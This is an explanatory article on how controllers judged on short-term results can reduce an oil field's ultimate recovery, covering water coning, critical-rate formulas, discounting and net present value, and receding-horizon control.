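# How short-horizon optimization by automated controllers damages long-term value, with oil production as the main case

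## What an oil-field controller does and how its success is measured

The operator of an oil well can open its valve wider and sell more oil this month. In many fields this has no other effect. In others, the faster flow draws water into the well. For years afterwards, the well produces oil mixed with water, and someone has to separate the water and pay to dispose of it, while some of the oil the well could have reached stays in the rock. Oil production is a well-documented example of a wider problem, in which someone who controls a slow process but is judged on quick results can improve those results by using up something nobody measures. Engineers, economists and regulators have argued for decades about how often this happens in oil fields and what to do about it.

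A controller is a program or a person that repeatedly sets the inputs of a process, such as valve openings or injection rates, to pursue an objective. Its horizon is the length of time over which results count toward that objective. A shift supervisor with a monthly output target has a horizon of a month, even if the supervisor knows about effects over the following decade.

### How oil gets to a well

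Oil sits in the connected pores of buried rock, at high pressure and temperature. Gravity sorts the fluids by density, so gas typically lies on top, oil under it and water at the bottom. A new well creates an area of low pressure. Fluids flow towards it, and fluid from farther away takes their place. *The Defining Series*, an explainer from the oilfield services company SLB, classifies reservoirs by what drives the oil to the well. Where gas bubbles out of the oil and expands, average recovery is about 15 per cent of the oil. Where a cap of gas expands above the oil, it is about 30 per cent, and where water presses in from a connected aquifer, about 40. Reservoirs with both a gas cap and an aquifer average 50 per cent, with a range of 5 to 85, and SLB notes that producing from them slowly may greatly increase the total recovered.

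So the effect of production speed depends on the reservoir. A reservoir is rate-sensitive if its ultimate recovery, the total oil or gas it produces before its owners abandon it, depends on how fast they produce it. Water coning can make a reservoir rate-sensitive. When a well produces too fast, the water beneath it rises faster near the well than elsewhere, forming a cone, and above some critical production rate the cone reaches the well's openings.

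A reservoir's natural pressure runs down as oil is extracted. Van den Hof, Jansen and Heemink, in *Recent developments in model-based optimization and control of subsurface flow*, put the yield of this primary stage at 5 to 15 per cent of the oil. That is well below most of SLB's averages, but such figures vary a good deal with the fields included and the cut-off date. Operators then commonly turn to waterflooding, in which they drill injection wells and pump in water to keep up the reservoir pressure and push oil towards the producing wells. Van den Hof and colleagues reported in 2012 that waterflooding accounted for more than half of US oil production. Methods of this kind can recover between 20 and 70 per cent of the oil, though further recovery stops being profitable, on average, at between 30 and 50 per cent. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate gives an average of about 50 per cent for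 Norway's fields in 2026.

Reservoir rock is uneven, so water runs ahead in fingers through the more permeable layers rather than advancing as a flat front. It may reach a producing well while other parts of the reservoir still hold most of their oil, and from then on the well produces water along with oil. When the water share passes an economic limit, the operator closes the well ("shuts it in"). The oil that the water went around, which engineers call bypassed oil, remains in the rock, and there may be no open well left to produce it.

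### What the operator can set and what the meters show

A controller acts on the reservoir only through the wells. At a producing well, it can set the choke, an adjustable valve that throttles the flow. Course material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) also lists pump frequency and the rate of gas lift, which is gas that the operator feeds into the well to lighten the column of liquid. At an injection well, the controller sets the pressure or the rate of water injection. It can't set both the pressure and the flow rate of a well independently, because fixing one determines the other. Some newer "smart" wells have a separate underground valve for each section, so the operator can throttle a layer that has started to produce water and leave the others open.

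An oil-field operator gets results every day. Public data from Volve, a Norwegian field that closed in 2016, show what these results can include. The copy at the PetroData Repository has a row for each well and day, with the hours in operation, pressures and temperatures, the choke opening, and the volumes of oil, gas, water and injected water. It has no column for the position of the water front or the amount of bypassed oil. Recorded volumes can also be inaccurate. Companies measure a field's total oil very accurately because taxes and sales depend on it, but Van den Hof and colleagues report that errors of tens of per cent are not unusual for the water and gas of individual wells.

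The effects of a valve change also arrive at different times. When an operator changes a valve, pressures away from the well respond almost at once, but the saturations (the shares of the pore space that oil and water fill) respond late, sometimes very late. The extra oil shows up in this week's figures, while the water that the change set moving may arrive years later, when it is hard to trace to any one decision.

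An oil field can be produced only once, so its operator cannot repeat the process with a different strategy and compare the results. Equinor's *Disclosing all Volve data* reports that the Volve field started up in February 2008, peaked at 56,000 barrels a day and had produced 63 million barrels when it shut down. That total is its ultimate recovery. Its recovery factor, the share of the oil originally in the rock that a field eventually produces, was 54 per cent according to SEG Wiki's *The North Sea Volve Data Village*. This implies that the rock held roughly 117 million barrels before production and still holds some 54 million, though the starting amount is itself an estimate because nobody can measure it directly. The field ran for more than twice as long as its owners had planned. At its peak rate, it would have produced the same 63 million barrels in about three years. The production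 record cannot show whether a slower pace would have recovered more oil or a faster one less.

Overproduction means producing oil fast enough to lower a field's ultimate recovery. Identifying it requires comparing two histories of the same field, only one of which happens. The other has to be estimated with a reservoir model or by comparison with similar fields. The maximum efficient rate (MER) is a legal or engineering cap meant to mark the highest rate that does not reduce economic ultimate recovery. Whoever sets it must also estimate what the field would yield at rates it may never have run at. "Economic" here means that oil that costs more to lift than it would sell for does not count as lost.

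### Net present value

Ultimate recovery and the recovery factor are amounts of oil, with no regard to dates or costs. Companies want money, and prefer it early. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which they mark down later gains against present ones, and net present value (NPV) is the sum of all future cash flows after that markdown. For a waterflood, van Essen, Van den Hof and Jansen, in *Hierarchical Economic Optimization of Oil Production from Petroleum Reservoirs*, write it as

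$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_o\,q_{o,k}-r_w\,q_{w,k}-r_{inj}\,q_{inj,k}}{(1+b)^{t_k/\tau_t}}\;\Delta t_k$$

Here $J$ is the NPV, summed over $K$ time steps, and step $k$ lasts $\Delta t_k$ days. $q_{o,k}$, $q_{w,k}$ and $q_{inj,k}$ are the field's total rates of oil production, water production and water injection during step $k$, in cubic metres a day. Each cubic metre of oil earns $r_o$, each cubic metre of produced water costs $r_w$ to handle, and each cubic metre of injected water costs $r_{inj}$ to inject. The numerator is therefore the net cash flow for one day, and the denominator discounts it. In the denominator, $b$ is the discount rate, $t_k$ is the time of step $k$, and $\tau_t$ is the period that $b$ refers to, which is 365 days for a yearly rate.

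In their example, van Essen and colleagues value oil at 126 dollars per cubic metre, charge 19 dollars for produced water and 6 for injected water, and apply no discounting. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a cubic metre of oil sold ten years from now would add about 49 dollars to $J$ rather than 126, and a cubic metre of water produced that year would cost about 7 dollars rather than 19. Both changes would favour faster production, because the later oil gained by waiting would be worth less and the later water caused by hurrying would cost less.

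Time enters the formula in two ways that are easy to confuse. A higher $b$ gives later cash flows less weight, while a shorter span of steps excludes any cash flow after the last step, however large. If the span is a single day, $J$ is that day's cash flow. A daily production target is an even cruder measure because it omits the water costs.

The NPV formula holds prices constant for decades and has no term for drilling, platforms or tax. The other typical objective in this research is cumulative oil production. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) maximizes cumulative production and leaves NPV, along with "reservoir sustainability", to future work. The NPV formula also works for other slow underground processes if the prices are changed. In *Efficient Geothermal Well-Control Optimization via Diffusion-Surrogate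 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), revenue comes from heat instead of oil, and the costs are again those of moving fluid in and out of the rock.

Operators usually manage a waterflood by reactive control, which means running the wells at capacity and closing each one when it becomes unprofitable. At the prices above, a cubic metre of liquid from a producing well covers its costs until it is about 87 per cent water, or about 83 per cent if the cost of injecting a cubic metre of water is included. This method needs only a measurement of the water share and a price list, not a forecast. It does not account for whether reducing flow from one well today would have kept water away from another.

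NPV and recovery can also diverge, by an amount that depends on the discount rate. In *Economics*, Rose and Thompson value two ventures at a discount rate of 4 per cent. A single development well has an NPV of about 1.0 million dollars, and a larger extension project has one of about 2.7 million. But firms often also set a minimum rate of return. A project's rate of return is the discount rate at which its NPV falls to zero, about 45 per cent for the well and 28 per cent for the extension. A firm with a 30 per cent minimum would drill the well and turn down the extension, despite the extension's much higher NPV. Rose and Thompson warn that very high minimums tend to favour quick projects with small reserves over the long ones "that build corporations".

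A government may have a different goal, such as the highest possible recovery rate. *Effective resource management in mature areas*, on the official site Norwegian Petroleum, treats this as something to plan for from the design of the facilities onwards. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate observes that companies are giving lower priority to advanced recovery methods, partly because of strict profitability requirements. A company that does this may be correctly maximizing its NPV.

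### Production engineers and reservoir engineers

Within a single company, objectives differ by job. In *Decision Analysis for Long-term and Short-term Production Optimization*, Hasan, Gunnerud and colleagues (2013) studied Voador, a Petrobras field off Brazil. They write that reservoir engineers usually plan over years, looking for the best way to drain the reservoir, while production engineers work in days or weeks. These goals can conflict, and they say that in practice the short-term ones, such as the highest daily oil rate, often dictate how the operator runs the field. This is the judgement of specialists, some of them close to the operator, rather than a count of fields. Van Essen and colleagues similarly report that many companies acknowledge the case for life-cycle value but still adopt daily production as their objective.

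The long-term and short-term jobs involve different decisions and rely on models of different quality. Foss, in *Real-time production optimization and reservoir management at the IO center*, classes setting well locations and target rates as long-term work, and dividing the target among the wells and routing them into pipelines as short-term work. Codas Duarte (2016), in *Contributions to production optimization of oil reservoirs*, adds a third timescale of minutes, below those of years and days. Day-to-day models can use recent data, whereas the NTNU course material describes the long-term models as highly uncertain.

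A production engineer who prefers oil today to modelled oil in twenty years' time is sometimes right. When the engineer decides whether to hold a well back, the gain from doing so is only a model's prediction, and the model may be wrong about the rock or the oil price. Van den Hof and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify giving up production now for more production far in the future on the basis of such a prediction. Maintenance schedules and the capacity of surface equipment may also override the long-term plan. Full-field models are typically too coarse to represent coning near a well correctly, so an engineer who follows the plan faithfully could still draw water into the well.

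Software now makes some of these choices. Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, uses autonomous well control offshore. *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will first use AI agents in planning field development, with people overseeing the major decisions. Developers usually score such software, in oil fields and in other slow processes, on what they can measure soon. It is still unclear whether a more capable optimizer does more harm to whatever its score leaves out, or less because it can predict further ahead.

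## How fast production draws water into a well

Water coning occurs around a single well, where two forces oppose each other. An operator who produces too fast uses up the layer of clean oil between the well and the water below it.

Oil enters a well through perforations, holes the operator makes in the steel lining at a chosen depth. The drawdown is how far the pressure inside the well falls below the pressure in the surrounding rock. It pulls on the water under the oil as well as on the oil, so the water rises beneath the well. But water is denser than oil, and its extra weight pulls it back down. At a modest production rate the two forces balance, and the water forms a steady cone under the well while the well produces only oil. Above a certain rate, called the critical rate, they can't balance, and the water climbs until it enters the perforations. In gas coning, the same process pulls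 gas above the oil down towards the well.

PetroWiki's *Water and gas coning*, part of the Society of Petroleum Engineers' engineering reference, distinguishes coning from a rise in the water level across the reservoir. Coning happens only near the well and depends on the production rate. Because a well can produce water for either reason, water in a well doesn't prove that the production rate was too high.

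The theory goes back to Muskat and Wyckoff's *An Approximate Theory of Water-coning in Oil Production* (1935). They described wells in which water displaced part or all of the oil, often suddenly, once production passed a critical rate. They thought it practically impossible to calculate how a cone of water breaks into a well, so they analysed the steady cone that stays below the well.

Lucas, Blake and Kucera (1991), in *A Boundary-Integral Method Applied to Water Coning in Oil Reservoirs*, computed the height of that steady cone for an idealized well, a single point drawing oil from unlimited uniform rock. At about half the critical rate, the tip of the cone rises 19 per cent of the way from the original water level to the well. It rises 32 per cent of the way at three-quarters of the critical rate and 56 per cent at 98 per cent of that rate. The highest steady cone they found reaches 65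 per cent of the way, and with any further increase in the rate, the water breaks through. An operator who opens the valve in equal steps would therefore raise the water much more with the last steps than with the first.

### The critical rate of one well

Engineers usually estimate the critical rate with a formula of this form:

$$q_c = 0.00307\;\frac{\Delta\rho\;k_o\;h^2}{\mu_o\,B_o}\;q_{Dc}$$

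Here $q_c$ is the critical rate in barrels a day, measured at the surface. $\Delta\rho$ is the difference in density between water and oil, in grams per cubic centimetre, and the larger it is, the harder the water is to lift. $k_o$ is the permeability of the rock to oil, in millidarcies, and $\mu_o$ is the oil's viscosity in centipoise. More permeable rock or thinner oil reduces the drawdown needed to produce at a given rate. $h$ is the thickness of the oil layer in feet, and because the formula squares it, a layer twice as thick allows four times the rate. $B_o$, the formation volume factor, is the number of barrels that one surface barrel of oil occupies in the reservoir, where it still contains dissolved gas. The dimensionless factor $q_{Dc}$ accounts for the geometry, including how much of the layer the perforations take up.

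The constant 0.00307 only converts units. It is the product of 0.00708, the usual constant in these units for flow converging on a well, and 0.433, the pressure in pounds per square inch (psi) under one foot of fluid with a density of 1 gram per cubic centimetre.

PetroWiki's first example is a well in 150 feet of oil under a gas cap, with perforations in the lowest 60 feet. Turned upside down, it becomes a well over water, with perforations in the top 60 feet and 90 feet of oil beneath them. The permeability is 60 millidarcies, the viscosity 1.11 centipoise, the volume factor 1.25 and the dimensionless factor 0.120. The oil has a density of 0.714, and another of PetroWiki's examples supplies a density of 1.092 for the water, so the difference is 0.378. Then

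$$q_c = 0.00307\times\frac{0.378\times 60\times 150^2}{1.11\times 1.25}\times 0.120\approx 135$$

barrels a day. The well could produce much more than that. With a drawdown of 300 psi, PetroWiki calculates 275 barrels a day through 37.5 feet of perforations and 808 through the full 150 feet. For 60 feet, the same method gives roughly 400, about three times the critical rate. Holding up a cone 90 feet high takes a pressure reduction of only about 15 psi at its tip. The water can withstand a drawdown of more than 15 psi only because most of the pressure drop occurs very close to the well.

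Higher horizontal permeability raises the critical rate and the amount the well could produce in the same proportion, so PetroWiki concludes that it does not make coning easier to avoid. A thicker oil layer and a greater difference in density between the oil and water do make it easier.

These estimates are rough. For the gas version of this well, PetroWiki calculates the length of perforations at which the well's capacity equals its critical rate. A correlation that Schols fitted to simulations gives 22.5 feet and 187 barrels a day. One that Chierici and colleagues derived from physical models gives 37.5 feet and 275 barrels a day, a rate nearly 50% higher. Layers of tight rock can block the water's path and make either estimate inaccurate, so PetroWiki recommends such methods for screening and quick comparisons. In fractured rock, the critical rate varies from well to well, depending on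 where each one meets the fractures. Operators there generally produce above the critical rate, according to *Semi-analytical prediction of critical oil rate in naturally fractured reservoirs* (2019).

The concept of a critical rate is also open to doubt, because the formulas assume steady flow, with a distant source maintaining the pressure. *Investigation of gas and water coning behavior* (2011), a simulation study from Hanyang University and Korea Gas Corporation, found coning even at the calculated critical rate and attributed the discrepancy to this assumption. *Cone Breakthrough Time for Horizontal Wells*, by Papatzacos, Herring and colleagues, cites a proof by Ekrann that the critical rate approaches zero as the source of pressure support moves farther away. A large reservoir with weak support may therefore have no rate that keeps the water down permanently. The paper follows Ekrann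 in treating the time until breakthrough as more useful than the critical rate.

### Before the water arrives

Papatzacos and colleagues calculated that time for Troll, a Norwegian field where a thin layer of oil lies between gas and water. Their base case is a horizontal well 1,500 feet long in 43 feet of oil, placed at the depth where gas and water would reach it at the same time. Breakthrough comes after about five months at 16,000 barrels a day, ten months at 8,000 and 19 months at 4,000. Multiplying each rate by its delay gives between 2.3 and 2.5 million barrels in all three cases, and the differences are within the method's error of 5 to 10 per cent. Slower production here delays the water and gas but yields no more oil before they arrive. The thickness of the layer matters far more. At 4,000 barrels a day, breakthrough takes seven and a half years in a layer of 90 feet.

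The manager of such a well could double production from 8,000 to 16,000 barrels a day, meet a quarterly target and move to another job before any water appeared.

The manager also can't rely on a forecast of when the water will appear. The critical-rate formulas do not give a date, and separate methods for estimating one are approximate. *A Correlation of Predicting Water Coning Time* (Sobocinski and Conelius, 1966) presents an early method that is partly empirical and rests on limited data. Papatzacos and colleagues tried their own method on a horizontal well in the Helder field. Their best estimate was 42 days, but the water arrived in 10. They suggest that they may have assumed too much pore space for the water to fill, and the vertical permeability was also uncertain. An error of a month is tolerable when choosing a well design, but less so for a program that plans to raise the rate until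 just before the water comes.

The critical rate also usually falls during production, because the general water level rises towards the perforations as oil leaves the reservoir. If the water level rose by 30 feet in the worked example, the oil layer would shrink from 150 to 120 feet, and the squared term alone would cut the critical rate from 135 to about 87 barrels a day. The actual critical rate would be even lower, because the perforations would take up a larger share of the layer. An operator who kept production at a cautious 120 barrels a day would then exceed the critical rate.

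A controller that holds the flow constant can also destabilize a steady cone. *Gas and Water Coning*, a set of lecture notes from Alayen University, calls many steady cones only "pseudo-stable" and gives the example of a damaged well. If debris clogs the rock near the perforations, keeping the same flow takes a larger drawdown, which can pull a previously steady cone into the well. Daily production would stay on target until that happened.

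While the cone stands below the perforations, the well produces only oil, so a controller cannot tell from the oil rate or the water share how close the water is. Most instruments inside a well don't help either, because they measure only the rock right next to it. *Laboratory measurements and numerical modeling of streaming potential for downhole monitoring* proposes measuring the small voltages that arise when water flows through rock. Its model predicts that these measurements could detect approaching water several tens to hundreds of metres from the well. A controller could react to that signal, although the evidence for it comes from laboratory samples and a simulated well.

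### After the water arrives

Shirman and Wojtanowicz (1997), in *Water cone hysteresis and reversal for well completions*, found in theory and experiments that an operator who opens the valve until water appears cannot make the cone sink back by closing it slightly. At a production rate below the critical one, the forces on the cone balance at two heights. A cone that moves a little away from the lower, stable height returns to it, but one that rises past the upper, unstable height keeps rising. A cone that has reached the well is above both, so going back to a rate that was safe before breakthrough may leave it there. Shirman and Wojtanowicz report that the operator has to cut production far below the critical rate to bring the water down. Engineers call this dependence on past rates hysteresis.

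The fluids are most likely to separate again under gravity if the well is shut completely. According to the Alayen University notes, they often separate poorly unless conditions favour rapid settling, but such conditions are common where water lies under the oil. How far and how quickly a cone recedes therefore depends on the reservoir.

*Loss and Restoration of Water Coning Control* (Wojtanowicz and Jin, 2018) describes an extreme example from a heavy-oil field. The well had two sets of openings, one in the oil and the other in the water below it. The operator pumped water from the lower set to counteract the upward pull of the oil production, and the well produced a steady 18 barrels of oil a day for about a year. Then the operator stopped the lower pump for maintenance but kept producing from the upper openings. Almost at once, they produced only water, and the operator had to close the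 well.

Wojtanowicz and Jin fitted a simulation to the well's record and ran it for 25 years. When they rested the simulated well for a month and restarted it without draining the water, it produced almost only water. Oil production recovered when they restarted the drainage, but the well produced about a tenth less oil overall than if the pump had never stopped. The drainage removed 2,500 barrels a day from below so that the upper openings could produce 20 barrels of liquid. This oil is several hundred times as viscous as the oil in the worked example, and water moves through the rock much more easily than oil this thick, so a light-oil well would probably recover better from the same mistake.

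Wells that pump fresh water from above salt water have a similar problem. Zhou, Bear and Bensabat, in *Saltwater Upconing and Decay Beneath a Well Pumping Above an Interface Zone*, simulated what happens after the pumping stops. The raised salt water took a long time to sink, and the zone where salt and fresh water mix never returned to its original width. The slow sinking is relevant to oil wells, but the permanent widening is not, because oil and water do not mix the way salt and fresh water do.

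### Changing the well instead of the rate

An operator can also limit coning through the design of the well. Where oil lies above water, the usual method is partial perforation, in which the operator opens the well only to the upper part of the oil layer, leaving more oil between the openings and the water. This raises the critical rate but reduces how much the well can produce at a given drawdown. In the Hanyang simulations, shorter perforated sections delayed breakthrough, but the shortest caused such a large pressure drop that the well produced poorly.

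Horizontal wells avoid much of this conflict. They spread the flow along hundreds of metres of rock, so each stretch needs only a small drawdown, and the water rises in a long, low crest rather than a cone. In PetroWiki's example of wells under a gas cap, the horizontal well has a substantial advantage over the vertical one, whether or not fluids move as easily vertically as horizontally. This is a major reason companies drill horizontal wells in thin oil layers. The water crest can still break through into the well, as at Helder.

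Some operators have tried to block the vertical flow with barriers of cement or polymer. Others drill additional wells and run each at its critical rate, which is expensive. Laboratory work also supports the water drainage used in the heavy-oil field. In *Water coning reversal using downhole water sink* (1997), Shirman and Wojtanowicz used a transparent model to watch the cone form. By draining water from below, they pulled the cone down and got a "watered out" well to produce water-free oil again. *Numerical Simulation of Bottom-Water Coning Suppression by Artificial Barriers and Water Drainage* (2025) simulates both barriers and drainage in a reservoir in Xinjiang.

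These designs change how much water a given production rate draws into the well. A controller that learned its rate limits on a vertical well would set production far too low on a horizontal one in the same rock.

### Producing above the critical rate

Coning theory predicts whether water will reach a well but not ultimate recovery, since a well can keep producing oil along with water for years. The Reservoir Engineering Handbook's *Gas and Water Coning* lists lower overall recovery among the harms of coning, but that doesn't follow from the critical-rate formula. In *A Theoretical and Experimental Coning Study*, Mungan (1975) found that a higher production rate in a laboratory sand pack brought water in earlier but did not change oil recovery.

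Operators may also be unable to afford to stay below the critical rate. If the oil in the worked example had a viscosity of 300 centipoise, which Wojtanowicz and Jin use for their heavy-oil field, and nothing else changed, the critical rate would be half a barrel a day. According to PetroWiki, when the critical rate is below the lowest profitable rate, the operator has to exceed it or abandon the well. Jin and Wojtanowicz (2010) report from simulations in *Coning control and recovery improvement using in-situ water drainage/injection* that, for conventional wells in general, even a small improvement in recovery requires a lower rate and a longer producing life.

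According to PetroWiki, the best economic result may come from producing at a much higher rate and letting the well cone, because this can increase both the present value and the total oil produced "at any future date". Lucas and colleagues likewise warn that the fastest rate that keeps the cone steady may not be the best strategy, and suggest that it might be better to exceed that rate until the water arrives and then change it.

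In the worked example, suppose one operator holds the well at 135 barrels of oil a day, while another draws 400 barrels of liquid a day and accepts the water. The second operator gets more oil each day until water makes up about 66 per cent of the liquid. At the prices in van Essen and colleagues' waterflood example, the second operator also earns more each day until the water share reaches about 58 per cent, and by then has a large lead. Whether the first operator ever catches up depends on how quickly the water share rises after breakthrough and how long each well stays profitable.

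## Why a short planning horizon favours early extraction

Suppose an oil field has two possible production plans. The slow plan yields 100 units of oil a year for ten years, or 1,000 in all. The fast plan yields 160 units a year for four years, until water breaks through into the wells, and then 20 a year for six more, or 760 in all. Every unit sells for 1, and production costs nothing. The fast plan produces 240 more units than the slow plan over the first four years and 480 fewer over the last six.

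A controller with a four-year horizon compares 640 units from the fast plan with 400 from the slow plan and picks the fast one. A controller with a ten-year horizon and no discounting compares 760 with 1,000 and picks the slow one. With a seven-year horizon, the plans tie at 700. The controllers differ only in which years they count, and may have the same information about the field, including when the water will arrive.

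Discounting also favours the fast plan, but more gradually. If each year's sales count at the end of the year, the plans compare as follows:

| What the controller counts | Slow plan | Fast plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four years, no discounting | 400 | 640 |
| Ten years, no discounting | 1,000 | 760 |
| Ten years at 10 per cent a year | 614 | 567 |
| Ten years at 15 per cent a year | 502 | 500 |
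| Ten years at 20 per cent a year | 419 | 446 |

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers in that field express impatience as a discount factor $\gamma$ and multiply a reward $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$. For yearly steps, $\gamma=1/(1+b)$, where $b$ is the discount rate. The two plans break even when

$$60\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)=80\,(\gamma^5+\gamma^6+\dots+\gamma^{10})$$

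The left side is the fast plan's early gain, and the right side is its later loss. The two are equal at a discount factor of about 0.87, or a discount rate of about 15.3 per cent.

The weights $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ of an endless series of steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, a rough effective horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) reports that designers of some planning programs use this number as the search depth. At break-even it is about seven and a half years, close to the seven years at which the undiscounted plans tie. About a third of the total weight lies beyond this horizon, so it isn't a cut-off.

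The effective horizon also depends on the length of a step. For a program that resets valves daily, a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of only 100 days. To match a discount rate of 15.3 per cent a year, the daily factor would have to be about 0.9996.

### Three reasons for choosing the fast plan

The field's output of 160 units a year doesn't show why its controller chose the fast plan. There are at least three possible reasons, and each calls for a different response.

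The owner may be deliberately trading later oil for earlier money. An owner who discounts at 20 per cent may know that the fast plan loses 240 units and still prefer it, because its present value is 446 rather than 419. The controller is then doing what the owner wants. Anyone who objects has to dispute the owner's discount rate, or the owner's right to decide alone.

Alternatively, the controller's horizon may be shorter than the owner's. Suppose the owner discounts at 5 per cent but pays the field manager a bonus for output over four years. The manager picks the fast plan, which costs the owner about 121 in present value. The owner can fix the problem by changing the bonus, without learning more about the reservoir.

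The third possibility is that the controller's model omits the damage. Suppose the controller plans ten years ahead using the owner's discount rate, but its model leaves out water coning. For the fast plan, the model forecasts 160 units a year for six years and the last 40 in the seventh, so the plan appears to recover all 1,000 units, only sooner. The controller therefore chooses the fast plan at any positive discount rate. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the model predicts no loss in later years either. The owner needs a model that includes coning or an external limit on the production rate.

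The same forecast would be correct in a reservoir that is not rate-sensitive. Huseby and Haavardsson (2008), in *A Framework for Multi-Reservoir Production Optimization*, study fields where several such reservoirs share one processing plant. They assume that the rate a reservoir can deliver depends only on how much producible oil remains in it. They prove that if the objective rewards having produced more oil by each date, at least one best strategy is to keep the plant full for as long as possible and then open every valve fully. With a single reservoir of this kind, controllers with four-year and ten-year horizons would behave identically.

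### The case for taking the money early

Economists can defend the fast plan even though it loses oil. An owner who chooses the slow plan gives up 60 in each of the first four years to get 80 in each of the next six. That investment returns 15.3 per cent a year, which is why the plans break even at that rate. If the owner can earn 20 per cent elsewhere, the slow plan is a poor investment.

Suppose the owner picks the fast plan, spends 100 a year and puts the other 60 in a fund that earns 20 per cent a year. After four years the fund holds 322. Raising the field's income from 20 to 100 for the next six years takes only 266 of that, because the balance keeps earning 20 per cent. The owner can therefore spend as much as under the slow plan in all ten years, with 56 to spare at the end of year four. At a return of 10 per cent, the fund would hold only 278 after four years and would run out in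 year nine.

Fixed running costs can also justify fast extraction. If keeping the platform open costs 60 a year, the operator earns a profit of 400 either by following the fast plan and closing after four years or by following the slow plan for ten. If running costs are higher than that, the fast plan is more profitable even without discounting. Rising oil prices favour the slow plan. If the price rose by 5 per cent a year, the break-even discount rate would increase from 15.3 to about 21 per cent.

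So far the example has treated production capacity as free. *Rate sensitivity and the optimal choice of production capacity of petroleum reservoirs* (Nystad, 1987) considers rate sensitivity together with the decision of how much capacity to build. *On the Economics of Improved Oil Recovery* (Nystad, 1988) examines how an oil company should deplete a reservoir when the depletion policy determines the recovery factor, with an emphasis on up-front capital costs. The recovery factor then becomes partly an economic choice, and its best value is usually below the physical maximum.

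Capital costs can reverse the effect of a high discount rate. If each unit of yearly capacity in the example costs 0.45 to build, the 60 extra units that the fast plan needs cost 27 at the start. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, this cost cancels the fast plan's whole lead. An impatient investor might therefore build a small platform and produce slowly. But once a large platform exists, its cost is sunk, and a controller that only sets the valves will treat the spare capacity as free.

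A conservationist can accept this arithmetic and still object to the fast plan. The reinvestment argument requires someone to invest the early money for the people who would have had the later oil. A company may instead pay it out as dividends, leaving the loss to the state that owns the resource or to people not yet born. The company and the state may also have different investment alternatives, and therefore different discount rates. At 4 per cent, the rate in Rose and Thompson's example, the fast plan is worth 141 less than the slow one, but at 20 per cent it is worth 27 more. Discounting over long periods also gives very little weight to future people. At 10 per cent a year, a unit lost fifty years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a unit lost today.

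An economist could answer that the government should tax the early profits and invest them, rather than accept a lower return by leaving oil in the ground. This argument holds if the government does invest the money and can earn more than 15.3 per cent. The two sides can agree about the geology while disputing what return is available and who receives it.

### Putting a value on the oil left behind

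A controller can choose well without looking ten years ahead if its score includes a terminal value, which is a value assigned to the state of the field at the end of its horizon. After four years, the slow plan leaves 600 recoverable units in the field and the fast plan leaves 120. If each remaining unit counts for $v$, the four-year controller scores the slow plan at $400+600v$ and the fast plan at $640+120v$. It picks the slow plan whenever $v$ is above 0.5.

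With $v=1$, the scores are 1,000 and 760, the same as for an undiscounted ten-year controller. An owner who discounts at 10 per cent should set $v$ at about 0.73, since it takes six more years to sell the remaining oil. Without discounting, any value between 0.5 and 1 ranks the two plans correctly, so $v$ needn't be exact. If $v$ were above 1, a controller that could choose any rate would produce nothing, because a unit in the ground would score higher than a unit sold.

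Measuring the remaining oil is harder than choosing a price for it. After four years of the fast plan, the rock still holds 360 of the original 1,000 units, but water has cut off 240 of them. If the terminal value counts all the oil in the rock, the controller compares $400+600v$ with $640+360v$ and picks the slow plan only if $v$ is above 1. At that price, leaving all the oil in the ground scores higher than either plan. A terminal value can correct for the short horizon only if it counts just the recoverable oil, so whoever calculates it needs a model that includes the damage from coning.

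### Controllers that keep replanning

Many industrial controllers replan continually. In model predictive control (MPC), a program calculates the best plan over a window of fixed length, carries out only the first step, measures the result, then moves the window forward one step and calculates again. In economic MPC, the program directly maximizes profit or another measure of performance, rather than keeping the process near a set point.

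A plan over a finite window tends to run down whatever has no value after the window ends. Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, gives the example of a company that invests an amount $x$, gets back $5x^{0.34}$ a period later and divides this between spending and new investment. The aim is to maximize the sum of the logarithms of spending in each period. Every optimal plan ends with nothing invested, because money left at the end of the window adds nothing to this sum. In a long plan, however, investment stays near 2.23, the best level to hold permanently, for most of the window.

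Control theorists call this the turnpike property, because a driver on a long trip goes to the motorway, stays on it and leaves it only near the destination. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) describes it as a property of a wide class of long-horizon problems.

A controller that replans at every step may never carry out the sell-off at the end of its plan. Grüne, Semmler and Stieler (2015), in *Using Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Dynamic Decision Problems in Economics*, point out that with a window of $N$ periods, the controller is always $N-1$ periods away from its last decision. This protects the stock only if the window is long enough that the planned sell-off hardly affects the first step. In the investment example, the controller settles at an investment of about 1.4 with a window of two periods, about 2.0 with three, and 2.2 with five. The two-period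 controller never sells everything, but permanently holds about a third less than it should.

The damage can be larger when a process has more than one resting point. Grüne and colleagues simulate a firm that can settle at a capital stock of about 0.5 or about 4.2, depending on where it starts. With a planning window of 10 steps, the firm ends up at the low level from every starting point they tried. With 35 steps, some starting points lead to the high level, and with 50, the split between the two levels matches the one they calculated by a separate method. The discount rate is 4 per cent throughout, so the difference comes from the length of the window rather than from impatience.

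Replanning doesn't correct the four-year controller's choice in the oil example. The fast plan yields more over the first four years, so the controller starts by producing 160 units. An eight-year window would be enough to correct this, because over eight years the slow plan yields 800 units and the fast plan 720.

Lengthening the window does not always work, however. Grüne and Zanon (2024), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, describe a process whose deviation from its target doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it. The objective penalizes corrections but not the deviation, so doing nothing incurs no penalty however long the window is, and the deviation grows without limit. They prove that for a broad class of problems, a large enough penalty on the state at the end of the window keeps the process close to its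 target, provided the window is long enough. In this example, even a one-step window works if the penalty is $p$ times the square of the final deviation and $p$ is above 1, because each step then multiplies the deviation by $2/(1+p)$.

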